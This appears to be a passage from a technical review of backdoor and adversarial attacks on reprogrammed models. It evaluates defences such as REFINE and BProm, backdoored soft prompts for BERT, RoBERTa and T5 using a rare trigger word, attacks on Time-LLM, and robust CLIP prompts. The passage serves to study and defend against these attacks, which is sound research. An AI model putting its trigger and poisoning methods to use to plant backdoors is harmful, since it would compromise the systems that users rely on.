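$$\mathcal{L}_{sup} = \sum_i \frac{-1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(\tilde x_i\cdot\tilde x_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(\tilde x_i\cdot\tilde x_a/\tau)}$$

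The dot product $\tilde x_i\cdot\tilde x_p$ measures how similar two transformed pictures are, and $\tau$ controls how much differences in similarity affect the loss. In a batch of two dogs and a cat, a dog contributes about 0.13 to the loss if its similarity divided by $\tau$ is 2 with the other dog and 0 with the cat. If those values are swapped, it contributes about 2.13.

After training, the transformed pictures contain nothing a person would recognise, although those of the same class look alike. Neither loss term involves a trigger, and none of the U-Net's training pictures contain one.

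### Results against seven backdoors

The main experiments used ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for 50 ImageNet classes. The developers planted seven kinds of backdoor, one at a time. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for REFINE and two of the six rival defences. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate in brackets, both in percent.

| Attack | Trigger | No defence | BDMAE | BTI-DBF | REFINE |
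|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small square | 91.24 (100) | 89.53 (3.18) | 89.14 (5.60) | 90.43 (0.78) |
| Blended | Faint second picture | 91.04 (100) | 89.08 (84.80) | 87.44 (61.52) | 89.85 (1.73) |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 91.15 (99.97) | 87.45 (99.92) | 88.64 (4.37) | 90.33 (0.97) |
| PhysicalBA | Patch trained to survive changes to the picture | 93.77 (99.99) | 93.07 (3.76) | 91.74 (9.53) | 90.82 (1.69) |
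| BATT | Rotation | 92.48 (100) | 91.71 (100) | 89.89 (4.80) | 90.54 (1.21) |
| Label-consistent | Square, with no altered labels in training | 92.12 (95.95) | 90.18 (4.62) | 89.52 (88.92) | 90.97 (0.80) |
| Adaptive-Patch | Patches designed to evade detection | 91.34 (97.17) | 89.14 (10.30) | 88.94 (45.99) | 90.30 (0.81) |

REFINE is the only defence in the study that worked against every attack. It lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most three points. On the ImageNet classes, attack success fell to between 0% and 2.71%. Clean accuracy on those classes rose for three attacks and fell for four, by as much as 4.5 points, although the developers say it improved.

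REFINE also kept attack success below 3.5% on three other architectures trained on CIFAR-10.

### Is the trigger gone, or has its label changed?

A low attack success rate may not mean that REFINE has disabled the trigger. Suppose the attacker's target is "airplane" and the user's shuffle maps "airplane" to "cat". If the trigger still works, the model outputs "airplane" and the user sees "cat". The attacker has caused an error, but a test that counts only final answers of "airplane" records a failed attack.

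The study's success rate appears to count only the original target label, so it would miss triggered pictures that get a different wrong label. The published results don't report how many triggered pictures get the right label.

Indirect evidence suggests that REFINE usually disables the trigger. If a CIFAR-10 classifier with no backdoor misclassified 10% of pictures and spread its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would put about 1.1% of the pictures from other classes into any given class. REFINE's seven success rates in the table average 1.14%. If the trigger were still sending every picture to some other class, the rates should be close to zero. For a BadNets backdoor, the developers also show that the model's internal features for clean and triggered pictures overlap after the transformation.

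The result of a further experiment on a WaNet backdoor is harder to explain this way. The protected model misclassified about 12.6% of clean pictures, but the attack success rate was only 0.04%, or about four test pictures. Ordinary errors would produce a much higher rate, so the trigger may still have been pushing pictures towards a wrong class other than the attacker's target.

### Which parts of REFINE matter

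Removing the shuffle left clean accuracy high, but attack success was between 62.94% and 99.53% for six of the seven attacks and 1.60% for the other, PhysicalBA. Removing the contrastive term instead left every attack success rate below 6% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 to 2.3 points. The shuffle therefore accounts for most of the reduction in attack success, although some of that reduction could come from renaming the attacker's target.

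The U-Net may also be doing much of the classification itself. REFINE raised the clean accuracy of backdoored vision transformers from 66–69% to 73–80%, and a filter that only removed triggers would not improve accuracy on clean pictures that much. The transformers probably labeled their training pictures far more accurately than new ones, which would have given the U-Net good labels to learn from.

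If so, a user might do as well by training a new classifier. The study provides evidence for this. To protect a model that a user can only query, the developers trained a substitute ResNet-18 to imitate a backdoored ResNet-50 on clean pictures. They then trained the U-Net on the substitute and attached it to the original model.

Even without a defence, the substitutes had attack success rates of 1.11% to 4.30% for six of the seven attacks. Their clean accuracy was also 2.4 to 3.6 points higher than that of the original models protected by REFINE. For those six attacks, the user could have kept the substitute. The exception was WaNet, whose backdoor carried over to the substitute with a success rate of 99.84%. The study does not explain how this happened when the training pictures were clean.

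### Data, computing time and an informed attacker

REFINE needs a lot of data to keep clean accuracy high. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, a model with a BadNets backdoor kept a clean accuracy of 91.20%. Clean accuracy fell to 83.93% with 10,000 images and about 78% with 5,000. Attack success stayed below 3% in each case. Training on CINIC-10, another dataset with the same ten classes, gave a clean accuracy of 88.39% and an attack success rate of 1.40%, so the images need not come from exactly the same source.

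Computing time is less of a problem. The process took about 37 minutes on one RTX 3090 graphics card, compared with 40 minutes for BDMAE and 15 for BTI-DBF. Once trained, the protected model classified 10,000 pictures in 6.3 seconds.

The developers also considered an attacker who knows how REFINE works. This attacker trains the suspect model with their own U-Net and shuffle, adding REFINE's loss to the usual backdoor training. The attacker hopes the loss will already be low when the user applies REFINE, so that the user's training will change little. The attack failed, with success rates of 0.98% on CIFAR-10 and 1.09% on the ImageNet classes. It also lowered the suspect model's own clean accuracy by seven to nine points.

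The user has an advantage because there are 1,334,961 ways to shuffle ten classes so that none keeps its name, and the attacker doesn't know which one the user will choose. However, this attacker doesn't train the trigger to work after it has passed through a U-Net. A stronger attacker would train it against many simulated U-Nets and shuffles, and would count any wrong answer as a success. C-AVP, the defence that gives each class its own prompt, also looked effective until Xu and colleagues included its prompts in the attack. REFINE's developers acknowledge that a more advanced attack might succeed and that they have no theoretical guarantee against one.

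### Using a prompt to detect a backdoor

*Prompting the Unseen* describes BProm, a method meant to detect whether a model has a backdoor. The user can send images to the suspect model and read its scores, but cannot see its weights or training data.

The method starts from the idea that each class occupies a region of a classifier's feature space. In a backdoored model, a small trigger can move a picture from any class into the attacker's target class, so the target's region must border all the others. A prompt for a new task must match the new classes to these regions, and BProm's developers argue that this distortion makes a good match harder to find. They call the problem class subspace inconsistency and expect it to lower the prompted model's accuracy.

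The detection procedure has four steps:

1. Take a small clean sample of the kind of pictures the suspect model classifies, and train ten clean models and ten backdoored ones on it. These are called shadow models.
2. Learn a prompt for each shadow model that makes it classify an outside dataset, usually STL-10.
3. Learn a prompt for the suspect model on the same dataset by trial and error, using only its scores.
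4. Run the same outside pictures through every prompted model. Train a detector on the shadow models' scores, then apply it to those of the suspect model.

The detector is a random forest that combines the votes of 10,000 decision trees. It uses the full lists of scores, so it can detect differences between clean and backdoored models even if their accuracy is the same. MNTD is similar but uses no prompts, and it typically needs hundreds of shadow models. Preparing BProm with 20 ResNet-18 shadow models took 4.8 hours.

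### How well BProm detects backdoors

BProm's developers tested it on 30 clean models and 30 backdoored ones, using several kinds of attack. They trained the detector with BadNets only, so most of the attacks were not in its training. The next table gives the AUC averaged over the attacks in each experiment.

| Suspect model's task | Suspect model | Average AUC | Lowest AUC for any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
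| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 0.983 | 0.933 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 0.979 | 0.900 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 0.957 | 0.830 |
| CIFAR-10 | Swin transformer | 0.937 | 0.800 |

With ResNet-18, the best of the ten rival detectors averaged 0.963 on CIFAR-10 and 0.950 on GTSRB. BProm also worked when the suspect and shadow models had different architectures.

Other results in the same study are hard to reconcile with these scores. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker poisoned 0.3% of the training pictures with the Blended trigger, and BProm's AUC was 1.000. In another experiment, the attacker poisoned 5% with the same kind of trigger, and the AUC was only 0.607. It rose to 0.933 at 10% and 1.000 at 20%. If heavier poisoning makes a backdoor easier to detect, as the developers argue, the backdoor should have been hardest to detect at 0.3%.

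BProm also had an AUC of 1.000 on CIFAR-10 models with a tiny trigger that succeeded only 1.6% of the time. Those models hardly had a working backdoor, so BProm may have been detecting some other effect of the poisoned training data. That could still help someone avoid tampered models, but the result makes the proposed mechanism less convincing.

The choice of outside dataset can also affect detection. When the developers used SVHN instead of STL-10 to examine GTSRB models, the AUC for WaNet was 0.500, which is no better than guessing. They nevertheless describe detection as consistent across outside datasets.

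Direct evidence for the mechanism is also incomplete. With the Blended trigger, the accuracy of models prompted for STL-10 fell from 53.0% to 39.9% as the poisoned share of CIFAR-10 training pictures rose from 5% to 20%. This fits the explanation, but the tables don't include the accuracy of a clean model prompted in the same way, so it is unclear how much of the error the backdoor caused.

According to the BProm paper, the method struggles with all-to-all backdoors, in which the trigger sends inputs from each class to a different wrong class. Such a backdoor has no single target class whose region must border all the others.

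### A prompt trained for accuracy and a transformation trained as a defence

BProm's results are consistent with prompted models inheriting backdoors. Its developers measured how well prompted models performed on clean images but never tested them with the trigger. A backdoor could disrupt a prompted model's answers on clean images and still work when the trigger appears.

REFINE's results do need explaining, since the frozen weights still contain the backdoor. The main difference from an ordinary prompt is in what happens to the trigger on its way to the model. Suppose $x'$ is a picture $x$ with a trigger added. An ordinary prompt adds the same pattern to both, so the pattern cancels when one subtracts them:

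$$f_{in}(x') - f_{in}(x) = g(x') - g(x)$$

The prompt $\delta$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so the trigger changes the source model's input in the same way whatever prompt the user learns. A prompt can interfere with the trigger only by changing how the source model responds to it or, if the two overlap, by obscuring it. A U-Net, by contrast, computes a new image from each input, so it can produce nearly the same output for $x$ and $x'$.

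The defence needs both a transformation flexible enough to redraw the image and a label shuffle that forces it to do so. When the labels kept their old meanings, the U-Net failed against six of the seven attacks. The defence does not depend on a special loss, since attack success stays below 6% even without the contrastive term, when REFINE trains for accuracy alone, as ordinary reprogramming does.

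*REFINE* directly compares its method with ordinary reprogramming using a frame prompt. It applies both to backdoored ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10, without changing their task. The cells again show clean accuracy, with attack success in brackets.

| Method | BadNets | WaNet | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.18 (100) | 91.29 (99.91) | 92.54 (99.93) |
| Ordinary reprogramming | 75.51 (3.36) | 74.49 (25.76) | 75.49 (5.87) |
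| REFINE | 90.50 (1.05) | 90.64 (1.93) | 90.87 (1.76) |

Ordinary reprogramming also stopped most of these attacks, though it lowered clean accuracy by about 16 or 17 points. This suggests that a backdoor may not survive reprogramming unless the attacker has prepared for it. Yang and colleagues did not test this possibility with BadBone.

The drop in attack success may not be due to the prompt, however. A CIFAR-10 picture already fills the input of a CIFAR-10 classifier, so making room for a frame probably meant shrinking the picture. ShrinkPad, which also shrinks the picture but involves no learning, reduced the same three attacks to success rates of 13.37%, 34.79% and 9.34%. The label mapping for ordinary reprogramming is also unspecified in the comparison, so some of the drop could again come from renaming the target. Since the classifiers stayed on their original task, the results may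 not carry over to reprogramming for a new one.

### What either method might do against BadBone

BadBone is a harder case because the attacker trains the backdoor to work when the model is used with a prompt. A victim could try REFINE on the whole reprogrammed model, placing the U-Net in front of the prompt. The U-Net might remove BadBone's white square as it redraws the image. REFINE's label shuffle would also depart from the label mapping that the attacker recommends, and Yang and colleagues accept that this could weaken the attack.

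The victim would still need thousands of unlabelled pictures from the target task and have to train an extra network. This would reduce the savings that make reprogramming attractive, and anyone with that much data could consider training a separate classifier instead.

BProm seems less promising against BadBone. It relies on a backdoor disrupting the prompted model, but BadBone's training greatly improved ResNet-50's prompted accuracy on clean images. If the user's outside dataset resembled the attacker's target task, the backdoor could therefore raise prompted accuracy, reversing the usual warning sign. An unrelated dataset might reveal more, because the attacker prepared the model for only one target task.

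The untargeted version of BadBone could be particularly hard for BProm to detect. In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues trained it to move each triggered picture to the next class in the list, which is an all-to-all backdoor. MNTD, the detector most similar to BProm, also missed most of BadBone's ResNets.

Yang and colleagues tried six defences, but not REFINE or BProm. As of October 2026, no published test of either method on BadBone has been found.

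## Evidence from language, time-series and image-text models

Engineers also reprogram language, time-series and image-text models. We can't assume that these models have the same weaknesses as image classifiers, because an attacker changes different things and a "small" change means something different. There is also much less evidence about them. Researchers have planted backdoors in prompts for frozen language models and attacked one reprogrammed forecasting model, but most of the work on image-text models covers methods that only resemble reprogramming.

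Chen counts a language model as reprogrammed if an engineer adds trainable tokens to its input without changing its weights. *Understanding Model Reprogramming for CLIP via Decoupling Visual Prompts* similarly classes adding a learned pattern to CLIP's input image as reprogramming, but treats prompts that can be placed anywhere inside a model as slightly different.

### A poisoned prompt for a frozen language model

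A language model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers. A soft prompt consists of extra tokens whose numbers come from training instead of from real words. In *PPT*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2022) put 20 soft tokens in front of each text and trained only those.

To classify a film review, the model receives the soft tokens, the review, the word "is" and a blank. It scores each word $w$ that could fill the blank by

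$$\text{score}(w) = E_w \cdot h$$

where $h$ is the model's internal vector at the blank and $E_w$ is the vector for the word. If "great" scores higher than "terrible", the review counts as positive. This pairing of words with classes is the label mapping, so the whole system is a reprogrammed model and the results are direct evidence.

The attacker in this study publishes a prompt for others to download. To plant the backdoor, Du and colleagues inserted the rare word "cf" into some training texts and relabelled them with the attacker's class. They then trained the soft tokens on a mixture of one such text for every ten clean ones.

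They attacked three widely used language models on eight two-class tasks. The table shows five of the tasks. Each cell gives, in percent, the clean accuracy with an unpoisoned prompt, the clean accuracy with a poisoned prompt, and the attack success rate in brackets.

| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.71 → 90.48 (100.00) | 93.11 → 92.08 (100.00) | 93.57 → 93.57 (100.00) |
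| Offensive posts (OffensEval) | 83.60 → 84.76 (99.19) | 83.95 → 84.42 (99.35) | 79.77 → 79.77 (100.00) |
| Spam (Enron) | 98.70 → 98.68 (100.00) | 98.70 → 98.65 (100.00) | 98.32 → 99.07 (100.00) |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 83.81 → 83.96 (100.00) | 86.05 → 86.53 (99.92) | 92.53 → 81.36 (100.00) |
| Does one sentence imply another? (RTE) | 54.51 → 54.15 (100.00) | 62.81 → 65.34 (99.31) | 76.53 → 70.76 (100.00) |

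The lowest attack success rate across the 24 combinations was 99.19%. With a clean prompt, the trigger "cf" had a success rate of 10.51% for BERT on film reviews. Du and colleagues tested the trigger only on texts from the class the attack was not targeting, so this baseline probably consists mostly of ordinary classification errors.

Clean accuracy fell by no more than about one point in 22 of the 24 combinations. The exceptions were both with T5, which lost 11 points on QNLI and six on RTE, drops that a careful user might notice. Du and colleagues guess that T5 is more fragile on tasks that compare two sentences. The RTE loss is only 16 of 277 test items, but QNLI has 5,463 items, so chance is unlikely to explain the loss there.

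### How little the attacker needs

The trigger worked every time on film reviews, whether it was at the start, at the end or in a random position. But with pixel prompts on a ResNet, moving the trigger away from the prompt often made the attack fail. This is probably because the language models, like CLIP's vision transformer, can combine distant parts of their input from the first layer.

A single soft token, which is just 768 numbers in models of this size, was enough for a 99% success rate. A 20-token prompt could hold five backdoors at once, one for each class of a five-class film-review task, with average success rates above 99%. This did not damage BERT's accuracy, but T5's clean accuracy fell from 55.11% to 41.99%, although Du and colleagues say that accuracy was not damaged.

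They also reduced the number of poisoned texts. The film-review task has 60,613 training texts, so a poison ratio of 0.3% means about 180 altered ones. At that ratio, the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time on T5, 86.4% on BERT and 21.3% on RoBERTa. At 0.1%, it succeeded less than 17% of the time on all three. An attacker who could only add poisoned texts to a victim's training data might need fairly few. But these success rates may be too high for such an attacker, because the training formula gives clean and poisoned texts equal total weight, as Huang and colleagues' formula does for pictures.

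The attack is less reliable when the attacker doesn't have the target dataset. Du and colleagues trained a prompt on SST-2 and used it unchanged on IMDB, another set of film reviews. The trigger then worked 97.6% of the time with T5 but only 31.1% with RoBERTa. On unrelated tasks the trigger worked at least 83.2% of the time, but the prompt's accuracy was sometimes below 20% on a two-class task, too low for anyone to keep using it.

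Newer work has extended the attack to larger models. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes PoisonPrompt, which attacks both soft prompts and prompts made of real words. According to the survey, PoisonPrompt succeeded more than 90% of the time on six datasets and three large language models, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

Backdoors may be harder to hide when training data are scarce, which is when reprogramming is most attractive. *BadPrompt* (2022) tested older attacks on a dataset of only 32 training sentences. As the number of poisoned examples rose, the attacks succeeded more often, but accuracy on clean inputs fell sharply.

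These results don't confirm the image findings, even though the success rates are similar. Yang and colleagues argue in their SWARM paper that attacks designed for text prompts do not transfer directly to visual prompts, because text is made of separate words and an attacker cannot change it gradually. The same difference affects adversarial examples, since an attacker can't change a word by 1.6% and instead has to swap or misspell words without changing the meaning for a human reader. Du and colleagues tested only backdoors, and the near-zero robust accuracy of image classifiers doesn't show how robust a reprogrammed language model would be to reworded text.

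### A backdoor in the language model itself

A backdoor in an image classifier can fail after reprogramming because the victim's label mapping discards the attacker's label. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (2022) describes an attack on language models that avoids this problem by linking each trigger word to a chosen internal vector instead of a label. The victim's label mapping then maps that vector to one of the victim's classes, whatever the task.

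The attacker doesn't know in advance which class that will be, but can plant several triggers with different vectors. Suppose a task has two classes and each vector is equally likely to end up in either, independently of the others. With six triggers, the chance that at least one produces the class the attacker wants is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac12\right)^6 \approx 98.4\%$$

The triggers in that study kept working after the victim adapted the model to a new task. However, the victim trained the model's weights as well as using a prompt, so this is only indirect evidence about reprogrammed models. As with image models, freezing the weights should help the attacker, although a soft prompt could still disturb the vectors.

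*LMSanitator* (2023) adapts this kind of attack to victims who tune a prompt, and proposes a defence. In its example, an attacker publishes a language model supposedly good at detecting spam. A company builds a filter on it, and the attacker sends test messages to find which trigger gets spam through. The attacker needs no knowledge of the company's data or prompt, whereas BadBone's attacker needs data resembling the victim's.

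### How Time-LLM makes forecasts

Time-LLM, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a frozen language model to predict the next values in a series, such as hourly temperatures. A trained input module divides the recent values into short stretches and expresses each one as a mixture of the model's own word vectors, so that the model can process it. Time-LLM also puts written instructions before the converted series to guide the model towards a forecast, a technique called Prompt-as-Prefix. The frozen model processes both together, and a trained output layer turns the result into numbers. The input module serves as the input transformation and the output layer as the label mapping, except that the output is a forecast instead of a class.

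### An attack on Time-LLM

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) attacked eight forecasting systems in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*. Only one of them, Time-LLM, which they built on GPT-2, was a reprogrammed model. Four were versions of LLMTime, which writes a series out as text and asks a model such as GPT-4 to continue it. Another was TimeGPT, whose developers trained it on time series from the start. The last two, iTransformer and TimesNet, do not use language models.

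Each system received 96 past values and predicted the next 48. The attacker could query it but could not see its weights or the true future values. Their aim was to make the forecast resemble a random sequence $\mathcal{Y}$. They add a small random signal $\theta$ to the past values $X$, see how the distance $\mathcal{L}$ between the forecast and $\mathcal{Y}$ changes, and estimate a gradient:

$$g = \frac{\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{Y}-f(X+\theta)) - \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{Y}-f(X))}{\theta}$$

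They then change every past value by a fixed amount $\epsilon$, equal to 2% of the dataset's mean, with the sign of $g$ deciding whether each value goes up or down. (The printed formula moves with the gradient, which would push the forecast away from $\mathcal{Y}$. This is probably a misprint.)

The formula suggests that this attack uses only one random signal, which would make it weak. The numerator is a single number, so the signs of $g$ either all match those of $\theta$ or are all reversed. Suppose $\theta$ is (0.01, −0.02, 0.01) and adding it reduces the distance by 0.003. Then $g$ is (−0.3, 0.15, −0.3), and moving against it means raising the first and third values and lowering the second, as $\theta$ did. The attacker is choosing between a random pattern and its opposite, whereas PGD works out the best direction for each value separately.

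Even so, the attack substantially increased Time-LLM's errors. The table gives its mean absolute error (the average size of the gap between forecast and true value) and its error when Liu and colleagues added random noise of the same strength.

| Dataset | Unaltered input | Random noise | Attack | Increase under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers (ETTh1) | 0.202 | 0.231 | 0.248 | 23% |
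| Electricity transformers (ETTh2) | 0.361 | 0.355 | 0.441 | 22% |
| Istanbul traffic | 1.013 | 1.221 | 1.328 | 31% |
| Weather | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0.052 | 53% |
| Exchange rates | 0.188 | 0.194 | 0.256 | 36% |

The average increase is 33%, the largest of the eight systems. LLMTime with GPT-4 comes next at 30%, while iTransformer's error rose by 10% and TimesNet's by 4%. On ETTh1, though, noise raised Time-LLM's squared error slightly more than the attack did.

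It is unclear whether reprogramming caused this sensitivity. Time-LLM was the only system built on GPT-2, and it was trained on 10% of each dataset, while iTransformer and TimesNet were trained on all the training data. A better test would be to fully fine-tune GPT-2 on the same data as Time-LLM and attack both models.

A 33% increase in error also can't be compared with an image classifier's robust accuracy falling to zero, because a classifier's answer flips when one score overtakes another, while a forecast has no such threshold. The perturbation limits differ too. A change of 2% of the mean may be tiny for traffic counts that vary widely, but exchange rates usually move by less than that in a day, so someone might notice the altered values.

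Time-LLM's worst-case performance is probably worse than these figures, because GPT-2's weights are public and an attacker who also had the trained input and output parts could use PGD on the whole model.

Liu and colleagues consider adversarial training impractical for language-model forecasters because training at that scale takes so much computation. This is less of a problem for Time-LLM, because the engineer would train only the added parts, but each attack step would still have to run the whole language model. Liu and colleagues instead suggest filtering inputs or detecting unusual ones, and leave testing these defences to future work. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) proposes a plug-in detector for language-model forecasters used in energy, not specifically for reprogrammed models.

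### Making prompts for CLIP robust

CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with written descriptions. An image encoder turns the picture $x$ into a vector, a text encoder does the same for a description $V$, and the score is the similarity between them:

$$\text{score}(x, V) = \frac{\cos\big(f_{img}(x),\, f_{txt}(V)\big)}{\tau}$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences affect the result. CLIP does not need a trained label mapping because the engineer can write a description for each target class, such as "This is a photo of a truck".

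Suppose a picture of a truck has a similarity of 0.30 to the truck description and 0.27 to the cat description. If $\tau$ is 0.01, the scores are 30 and 27, and CLIP gives "truck" a probability of 95%. If an attack lowers the first similarity by 0.02 and raises the second by the same amount, the scores become 28 and 29, and CLIP gives "cat" a probability of 73%.

The direct evidence of attacks on reprogrammed CLIP concerns backdoors. Huang and colleagues planted them in pixel prompts with a success rate of nearly 100%. For adversarial examples, the closest study is *Understanding Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao, Geng and colleagues, 2023). They tried to make CLIP resist attacks on tasks it had not been trained for (zero-shot robustness), whereas in ordinary reprogramming the engineer trains the prompt on the target task.

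Mao and colleagues compared fine-tuning with visual prompt tuning, which covers both pixel patterns and learned tokens inside a model. They also compared training with and without text descriptions. In the text-guided version, the attack reduces the match between a picture and its correct description, and training restores that match.

Prompts were more effective than fine-tuning without text guidance, but less effective with it. This may be because fine-tuning without the text can damage the match between pictures and descriptions that zero-shot classification depends on, while a prompt leaves the encoders intact. When training protects that match, fine-tuning can benefit from its greater freedom to change the model.

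The approach improved robustness by an average of 31 points over the original CLIP on ImageNet and 15 other datasets. That figure is probably for fine-tuning, which worked better than prompts when text guidance was used, so it should not be taken as the gain available when CLIP is kept frozen.

Some later work changes the weights, such as *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), which uses richer descriptions to create the training attacks. Other methods keep CLIP frozen:

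- *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (2024) objects that earlier robust prompts needed a dataset as large as ImageNet. It trains prompts on a few examples instead, and reports similar zero-shot robustness with 1% of the data.
- *TAPT* (2024) adjusts visual and text prompts separately for each test picture. It makes CLIP's predictions more consistent across several views of the picture and brings its internal features closer to those of clean pictures. The reported gain against AutoAttack is at least 48.9%, presumably in percentage points, on 11 datasets.
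- *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) uses no trained prompt. It counters the attack by computing a new perturbation for each picture when the model is in use.

Unlike a fixed prompt, TAPT and the counterattack can respond to each image's perturbation, but they slow every prediction. C-AVP's failure is a reason to test both methods against an attacker who knows how they work before relying on them. The results for TAPT and the counterattack are encouraging for frozen models in general, but they are not evidence that an ordinary visual prompt can make CLIP robust.

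### Speech, molecules and medical data

The image results don't show how robust reprogrammed models are on speech, molecules or medical measurements. Each use needs its own definition of a small change. Slightly changing one pixel in a picture of a truck doesn't change the correct label, but replacing one building block of a protein can change what the protein does. The correct answer may then change too, in which case a different prediction would not be an error. Zhou and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment covers one medical use, but it still concerns small pixel changes.

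The attacks on PPT's language models, Time-LLM and CLIP were all experiments by researchers. They show what an attacker could do, but don't measure how often anyone attacks reprogrammed models in everyday use.
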